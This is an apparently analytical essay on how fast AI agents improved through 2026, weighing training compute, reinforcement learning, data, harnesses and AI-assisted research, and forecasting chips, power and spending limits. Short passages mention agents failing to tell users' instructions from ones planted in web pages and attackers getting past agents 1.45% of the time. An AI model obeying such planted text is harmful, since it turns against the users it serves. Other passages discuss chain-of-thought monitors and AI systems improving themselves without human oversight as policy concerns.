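Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, accepted in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that coding agents such as Claude Code had become impressive, but pointed out that nothing equivalent had appeared for other jobs. In one example, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport concluded that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees.

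Both accounts were largely right about 2025, but some of their examples are now out of date. The leading models can now operate common office programs through the screen, so drop-down menus are no longer much of an obstacle. Agents have also moved from programming into research. In September 2026, an earlier instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

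*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said its agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers. This measures the amount of work, not its value, and people at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. But agents that were reliable only in "very narrow use cases", as Marcus had predicted for 2025, could hardly do so much work.

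Agents can now complete tasks hundreds of times longer than GPT-4 could, because their error rate per step has fallen. Marcus was right that errors compound, but his argument depends on that rate staying high. He also had a point about scaling, since OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Agents nevertheless improved greatly over that period because developers found other ways to train and run them. These agents are still built around language models. They use ordinary programs to run tests and calculations, which is partway to the combination Marcus wanted, but they have no separately built model of the world.

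The doubts about understanding and security have held up better. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own faulty experiment resembles the kind of error Marcus described, where an agent produces what looks like research without detecting that it makes no sense. Marcus also cited a test in which attackers got past even the most secure agent 1.45% of the time, and agents still can't always distinguish a user's instructions from those planted in a web page. Newport's digital employee would have to handle such problems unsupervised, but on Epoch's tasks the best models of late 2026 still needed someone to check and repair their work.

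## How much of the progress is due to each driver?

GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. Between the two, developers changed almost everything about their models and harnesses, usually several things at once, and none has published how much each change contributed. Outsiders have to estimate the contributions from differences between released models, the dates when progress sped up, and a few experiments that changed only one thing.

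### Why the shares overlap

The drivers multiply one another's effects. Better pretraining makes reinforcement learning more productive, and extra computation at run time helps a model more if it has learned to reason. If removing either one of two drivers would eliminate most of a gain, most of that gain can be attributed to each, and the shares add up to more than 100%.

Compute also pays for the experiments that find better methods, so a better method is itself partly a product of compute.

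### Estimating algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. To measure it, Ho and colleagues first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then related each model's score to its training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, k determines how much capability rises with compute, and b represents the quality of everything else. If better methods raise b by Δb, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb / k) times less compute.

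The difficulty is finding k, because developers usually add compute and improve their methods at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore measured it within families of models that one company had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Only three families had enough results, all from Meta and with four models each:

| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Fall in compute needed per year | 95% interval |
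|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The average k is 0.168 and the average yearly rise in b is 0.297, which gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold a year. When k is low, compute appears to contribute less, so b accounts for more of the progress. Ho and colleagues don't know why k is so low for LLaMA 3.1. They are more suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

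The same figures give a rough split between training compute and everything else. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, of which the rise in b accounts for 0.30. The equation predicts the other 0.25 if training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year. Factors other than training compute would then account for slightly more than half of the progress, though the uncertainty in k means their share could be anything from a fifth to nine tenths.

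Training compute alone cannot explain the growth in time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, and their conversion implies that ten times the training compute makes a horizon about four times as long. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 12 hours would then take about 5,400 times GPT-4's training compute. Even if GPT-4 had used no more compute than GPT-3, the total would be 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Kaplan puts most of the Claude models of 2026 below 10²⁶.

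#### Why other estimates differ so much

A simpler method is to pick a capability level and measure how much less compute later models need to reach it. This measures how fast other developers catch up, and estimates have ranged from a 16-fold to a 60-fold reduction in compute per year. A few inefficient models can skew these estimates. If the first model to reach a level used ten times as much compute as it needed to, the next efficient model makes progress look ten times faster than it was. Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers can copy methods or train on a stronger model's output.

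In its newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI collected estimates of pretraining progress that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and found single trend lines that imply 30,000-fold. Statistical models like Ho's avoid relying on a few data points, but they require assumptions. An earlier model assumed that all companies' methods were equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could make the estimated rate much too high or too low.

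The essay's best guess is that the compute needed to get the same result falls about tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The evidence shows that developers need several times less compute each year, but it is too weak to support any particular number.

### New algorithms, better data or larger scale?

"Algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name for what these studies measure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their architectures are too similar for that to be plausible.

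Better data could account for much of the progress. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter them heavily, choose the mix carefully and add synthetic text aimed at the skills they want. They can also train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called *distillation*. The essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its larger teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. For agents, better data includes better practice tasks, and the SWE-Gym audit showed that repairing tasks can raise a model's score even when the method stays the same.

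It is still unclear whether data can explain the whole gain. Ho and colleagues found sixfold progress a year even after excluding distilled models. But capabilities have also improved without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than new architectures that need scale do.

#### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Some methods help large models much more than small ones. The essay treats *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as the most direct evidence. The paper compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older type. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer matched an LSTM with 6.3 times as much compute, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it matched one with 26 times as much. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

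Compute and architecture can't be assigned fixed shares of the progress, because the gain from a new architecture depends on how much compute is used. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP to a Transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. An LSTM would need 780 times the original compute to match the Transformer. If the developer adds the compute first, compute contributes a factor of 30 and the new architecture a factor of 26. If the developer changes the architecture first, the architecture contributes a factor of 6.3 and compute a factor of 124. On a logarithmic scale, the architecture's share of the same improvement is 49% in the first case and 28% in the second.

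Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data. If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from these two older ones, whose benefits grew as companies scaled up. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by a factor of 100,000 in compute.

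### The speed-up of 2024

If progress sped up just after developers changed something, that change is a plausible cause. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models gained 0.35 points a year until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards, 1.95 times as much. Epoch AI found a similar 90% acceleration on its capabilities index, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024.

An apparent acceleration in a short series of results is weak evidence that progress has sped up. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures and checking how well each predicted the later ones. On three of these, the capabilities index, time horizons and a set of mathematics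 tests, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The April date is compatible with reasoning models as the cause, even though OpenAI did not announce o1 until September. A fit made of two joined lines can't show a sudden jump, so it tends to bend before it.

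OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved during this period, so the progress probably came from something after pretraining. On Ho's scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. About 70% of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (0.74 of 1.05 points) came between GPT-4o and o3, which have practically the same pretraining loss. By Ho's conversion, that 0.74-point gain makes the time horizon about 15 times as long.

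That figure combines the effects of reinforcement learning and the longer reasoning it made possible at run time. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded both within a few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Experiments can't fully separate their effects either, because each depends on the other.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic's own trend sped up later. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks inside the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did from March 2024 until then, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to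 2.9.

The measure is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it mainly reflects tasks with clear answers. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

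#### One larger model?

Part of the apparent acceleration could have come from a single unusually capable model. Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's largest, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace. The scores of newer internal models make that explanation much harder to defend.

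Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in overall training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can less easily rule out an increase in reinforcement learning. METR saw Anthropic's figures on it, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

#### AI systems that help with research

METR tentatively estimates that AI help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

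The 80% is a share of the acceleration, which is only part of the progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI help supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, which is 38% of Anthropic's current progress.

### AI help or research compute?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if AI makes them more productive, their company has a strong reason to give them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

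software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes each researcher four times as productive and the company also quadruples research compute. Software progress then becomes 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that increase and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44 percentage points to AI and 36 to research compute. AI's share of Anthropic's total current progress then falls from 38% to about 21%.

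METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. One Anthropic employee described being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. This supports the idea that experiments limit progress once agents can write the code.

The argument depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its research compute. For labour to account for 80% of the effect and compute for the other 20%, compute can have grown by only about the cube root of the gain in labour, or 1.6-fold in the example above. The expense of buying chips, or of taking them away from customers, might have limited growth to that amount, but the published spending figures don't show whether it did. In You's analysis, Anthropic's total compute spending grows fourfold a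 year. However, research compute explains an acceleration only if it has recently grown faster than before, because a steady rise would already be part of the old trend.

METR and Tadepalli may also be describing the same events but assigning credit differently. If Anthropic expanded its experiments because AI had made them easy to set up, METR can credit AI with the entire result, while Tadepalli divides it between the researchers' time and the chips. Both would be right about what happened, but Tadepalli's version is more useful for working out what a limit on research compute would do.

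#### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers have to become much more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't make the runs larger, so software has to improve more than twice as fast. Software progress also depends on compute for experiments, not just on labour.

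Greenblatt's exponents and the split from Ho and colleagues show the size of this effect. The table assumes that AI speeds up only the researchers and that both kinds of compute keep growing at their old rates:

| Researchers' speed-up | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 4-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 12-fold | 3.9-fold | 2.6-fold |

Researchers would have to work about six times as fast for overall progress to reach 1.9 times its old pace. The true figure is probably higher, because faster work uses up the easiest improvements sooner. Cotra accounts for this and estimates that they would have to work roughly ten times as fast.

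Estimates of the speed-up vary widely. Cotra cites informal reports of a roughly 12-fold speed-up from Anthropic employees who use internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company also found that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, but thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) infers from the eightfold increase that researchers' output has more than doubled, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model.

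People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them without help, so I wouldn't rely on these reports alone.

 A randomised experiment is better evidence, and METR has run a small one.

### Changing only the model or only the harness

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone had the same task, so the gain came from the model. However, the comparison covers only one task, and it shows the gain over an older model, not over working without AI.

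Earlier experiments on agents allow a rough comparison between models and harnesses. Percentages are awkward for this, because five points mean more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so the table also shows how much each change multiplied the odds of success:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Success rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell to SWE-agent's commands | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0% to 18.0% | 1.8 |
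| Structured calls to code | GPT-4 Turbo | 52.4% to 74.4% | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Pretrained model and type of harness (Nebius) | 11.4% to 39.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro | Plain shell | 11.0% to 74% | 23 |

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the harness, even allowing for the different versions of SWE-bench in the last row. For the example agent whose odds of success are multiplied by 0.55 each time task length doubles, SWE-agent's commands would increase the time horizon by about one doubling, and the newer model would increase it by about five doublings.

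The benefit of a harness also depends on the model, since recent models do well without SWE-agent's special commands.

Very long tasks are an exception. The port of Bun needed both a harness to divide up the work and a model good enough to translate the files, so there is no useful way to say which contributed more.

### Do time horizons follow the supply of training data?

Another theory is that time horizons grow because developers keep acquiring longer and harder tasks for their models to practise on. METR's chart would then mostly reflect the supply of training tasks in software, which developers need compute and algorithms to use.

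The pattern of progress offers some evidence that practice tasks matter. Agents have done best in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so produce practice tasks in bulk. METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer through the screen. Epoch AI's fourth measure of acceleration uses WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems on which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, possibly because developers had not trained for that setting. However, the series has only about a year of results from before those models, so a change could have gone undetected.

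But a supply of long tasks can't be the whole explanation. In Ho's data, a capability score based on 38 varied benchmarks accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons. For single benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. So horizons rise along with general ability, including ability on short questions. Both also rise over time, which would produce some correlation even if they had separate causes. Sinha's experiment provides better evidence, because larger models carried out more steps of a simple sum even though they hadn't been trained on longer sums.

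A direct test would keep the model and the training compute fixed and vary only the length of the practice tasks. The second stage of the Nebius team's training came close because it allowed longer runs. But the team also changed the selection of tasks, so the result is weak evidence either way. Leading companies could run the direct test, but they keep the length and number of their training tasks secret.

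#### Training for the test

If developers train towards the kinds of task researchers measure, scores will rise faster than general ability. Companies' different priorities already show in the results. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests recognising places in images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

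Training towards the measured tasks can produce real skill. An agent that has practised fixing thousands of bugs is more useful to a programmer, even if it has become no better at planning research. But such training also affects the estimates of each driver's contribution, because they all start from benchmark scores. For work that no program can check, the estimates probably overstate how much reinforcement learning has helped and may understate how much broad pretraining has.

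### The drivers compared

The contributions below overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Driver | Likely contribution since 2023 | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Important, perhaps a little under half of the gain in general capability up to 2025 | Ho and colleagues' comparison of model families; longer execution by larger models | High that it mattered, low for the share |
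| Reinforcement learning with reasoning at run time | The largest driver in 2024 and 2025, with about 70% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly equal pretraining loss | High for the direction, moderate for the size |
| Better data and practice tasks | Probably large, and part of both drivers above | Distillation; training on repaired tasks; fastest progress where checking is easy | Moderate that it was large, low for the share |
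| AI help with research | Probably small before late 2025, then 20 to 40% of Anthropic's current progress | METR's assessment and Tadepalli's reply | Low |
| Harnesses and tool interfaces | About one doubling of the time horizon on short tasks | Tests of several interfaces with one model | Fairly high for short tasks |
| Context handling | Small on tasks that nearly fit in the window, essential for work lasting days | Compaction experiments; the port of Bun | Moderate |
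| Shared data formats | Small at the leading companies, larger for academic groups | Training on combined data with the Agent Data Protocol | Moderate |

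## How long can the drivers keep growing?

The companies that build agents have increased their compute several-fold each year, and few people expect that pace to last into the 2030s. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a slowdown would affect agents' time horizons.

### A model of a compute slowdown

In this model, the time horizon Y depends on *effective compute*, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithm quality A. A method that halves the compute needed for a result doubles A.

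Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute of their own, E:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Faster growth in A would use up the easy ideas and slow down again, while slower growth would speed up as the number of experiments increased.

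The horizon's growth rate then depends on both kinds of compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total,

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons.

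They estimate γ at 0.454 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, which makes the multiplier 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, horizons double every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of seven months. If compute grows twofold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, horizons double every 13.6 months.

The researchers based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. An agent would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

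### Does the model hold?

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. The models in each family differ in size but share training methods. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend flattened slightly at the top of that range. If the flattening is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

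The recent trend is a bigger problem for the model. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. By the formula, that would require compute to grow more than 13-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's is probably growing faster. But Anthropic's spending on compute is growing only about fourfold a year, so a 13-fold rise in its computing power is unlikely. Something other than the quantity of compute has probably sped up.

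The 2033 date now looks far too late. If the best agents have a horizon of about 40 hours, a working month of 170 hours is two doublings away. They would reach it in mid-2027 at the current pace, and in spring 2029 even with a doubling time of 14 months. Slower compute growth could still mean slower progress, as the model predicts, but starting from a higher level.

#### Progress from software alone

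The model leaves out researchers. It treats compute for experiments as the only limit on better algorithms, which rules out a *software-only singularity*, where AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues state this openly and also give a version with labour:

growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of labour)

With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, this changes little. Halving compute growth slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But agents now do some of the researchers' work, so effective labour can grow much faster than the staff. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the formula implies that effective labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons growing at the same rate. Anthropic's staff have reported gains of that order, but nobody has shown that such growth can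 continue year after year.

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, examines whether progress can keep accelerating with fixed compute and human labour. It can only if AI systems quickly take over more research tasks and quickly get cheaper to run on the tasks they already do. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems are probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that the rate of efficiency gains is borderline. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the paper's simulations. The rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together.

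Efficiency gains are also easy to overstate, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But at 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods might match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. If compute stopped growing, the company would get only the smaller gain.

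Davidson thinks companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the error small, but this is a guess about what they do internally. He asks them to publish the figures. Until they do, the assumption behind the slowdown model has a roughly even chance of being right.

### Chips, power and money

The supply of compute is still growing fast. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

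A company's AI compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the company's share rises. If a company starts with a tenth of the total and its compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5- to threefold, it will have 40% of the total after three to five years. After that, its compute can't keep growing much faster than the total for long.

Data centres do not look like the tightest limit for 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), a forecast from the research firm SemiAnalysis, projects more than 50 gigawatts of new capacity that year, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. Forty sites with a combined capacity of more than 24 gigawatts are already at an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts in total, though his estimate appears to be a hunch. Labour shortages and waits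 for grid connections delay many projects, and some developers generate power on site to avoid waiting for the grid.

Even if the buildings are ready, chips may be scarce. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* An AI processor has to be packaged with its memory, so a shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished product.

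Money may run short soon afterwards. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts of AI chip spending in 2028 to 2030 by 28 to 41% (456X Semi-AI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*). It did so mainly because the AI labs' revenue was growing more slowly and financing was tighter. It now forecasts spending of $627 billion in 2027 and $796 billion in 2029, a rise of only 13% a year.

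Most of the cut comes from lower prices, so computing power should fall by less than spending. If each dollar buys a third more computing power every year, new capacity would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Under Whitfill's rule, that would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to about eight months. Compute is therefore unlikely to stop the trend in 2027, but it could slow it considerably by 2029.

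### Has reinforcement learning run out of room?

Developers could expand reinforcement learning with little extra compute only while it was a small part of a training run. In early 2026, some forecasters therefore expected the fast progress since 2024 to end and horizons to return to doubling every seven months sometime in 2026 or 2027.

By November 2026 there was no sign of this. Even the upper end of METR's interval, 4.9 months, is well below seven months. The early version of the forecast has failed, but the forecast could still come true in 2027.

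One possible reason is that a training run costs little compared with a lab's total spending. Suppose reinforcement learning accounts for half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run that costs $140 million. Using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning would raise the cost of the run to $770 million, less than 9% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Another tenfold increase would raise it to $7.1 billion, or about 80% of that spending. On these assumptions, developers could easily afford one more tenfold increase but not two.

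Another possibility is that reinforcement learning did slow and pretraining made up for it. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. Time horizons can't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer could do so by publishing one pretrained model's scores after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning.

### When would an agent cost as much as a person?

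Users have little reason to buy more computation at run time once an agent costs more than the person it would replace. At present prices that point is far off for most software tasks. Suppose an agent spends $50 on a task that takes a person eight hours, at $120 an hour. The point at which the agent stops being cheaper depends on how quickly its costs rise with the length of the task:

| If the agent's cost grows with | The agent costs as much as a person at |
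|---|---|
| task length | no length |
| task length to the power of 1.5 | about 2,900 hours, or a year and a half of work |
| the square of task length | about 150 hours, or a month of work |

Costs would rise with the square of task length if an agent reread its whole history at every step. Caching and compaction prevent most of that, so the first two rows are more realistic. Falling token prices raise the limit on task length, and if they halved, the length in the second row would quadruple.

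Scarcity could keep prices up. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, May 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That capacity is growing quickly too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in the underlying computing power, because newer chips suit this work better.

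For open-ended work, something other than the cost of tokens may limit progress first. In METR's NanoGPT speedrun, the agents ran out of improvements to find, so cheaper tokens would not have helped much.

### Can developers build tasks that last for weeks?

Testing an agent on month-long tasks is expensive because someone has to time people doing them. Training tasks don't require timing people. They need only a starting state and a reliable way to check the result, and existing software can supply both. A developer can take a large program with thorough tests, remove its code and have an agent rebuild it. The agent can also translate the program into another language, as Sumner's agents did with Bun.

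The time each attempt takes is harder to reduce. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, it needs 20 hours for a task that takes a person 200. A thousand rounds of training on such tasks, one after another, would take more than two years. Developers can overlap the rounds, but then the model learns from attempts by older versions of itself. Developers will probably train mostly on shorter tasks, reward partial progress on long ones, and rely on skills from the shorter tasks carrying over.

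AI systems can already write tasks cheaply, as SWE-smith showed with its bugs, but reliable checks are harder to produce. Even SWE-Gym's tests, which came from real projects, often rejected correct solutions. In software, a model that writes tasks can check answers against an existing program, but it has no such reference for a research plan or a hiring decision. Agents are therefore likely to run short of good practice tasks in those areas well before they do in software.

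### Proposals to slow down

Developers could also limit progress on purpose. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants them to agree on "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

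Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would enter that range about five months after Astra and fall below it about six weeks later. OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than Astra. Companies that want a limit in this range have very little time to agree on one.

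Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures and wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. But he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have allowed o3, whose loss was practically the same as GPT-4o's. The two companies' losses are also not currently comparable, but measuring loss per byte on the same secret text would make them so.

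Limits on training compute have also become less attractive. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN argues that this is a problem for agreements that depend on monitoring the largest computer clusters, because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be able to train dangerous models.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research instead. Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their compute, and use at most 15% of it to make AI more capable. In the proposal's example, an unrestricted company uses 64%. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for research compute, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the speed of software progress. The effect would be larger if the cap also left less compute for the agents that help with research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay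 an intelligence explosion by about a year.

Anthropic has started to publish some of the necessary figures and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to verify them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so these ideas depend on most leading developers taking part.

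### Forecasts

The most aggressive detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

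Their main reason is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to imply that AI alone has made progress there 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of that by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Extrapolating the recent pace gives a date between July and September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR's estimate is uncertain, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's dates have moved quickly. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they preferred other measures.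 They thought it unclear which time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

| Forecast | Main reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | Compute growth slows from about 2028 | Agents reach that horizon before 2029 |
| Seven-month doublings return by the end of 2027 (early 2026) | Reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep scaling | Horizons still double in less than five months in late 2027 |
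| Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | AI already speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold | The speed-up in mid-2027 is no greater than today's |
| More than 50 gigawatts of new data centres in 2027 (Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, October 2026) | Sites under construction and signed leases | Developers complete fewer than about 40 gigawatts |
| $796 billion of AI chip spending in 2029 (SemiAnalysis, November 2026) | Slower lab revenue and tighter financing | Orders for 2028 already exceed that amount |

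The first three forecasts should be easy to tell apart by the end of 2027, if researchers can still measure time horizons. At the current pace, the best agents would by then have a horizon of nearly 500 hours, or about three months of work, but METR's longest tasks take only 200 hours.
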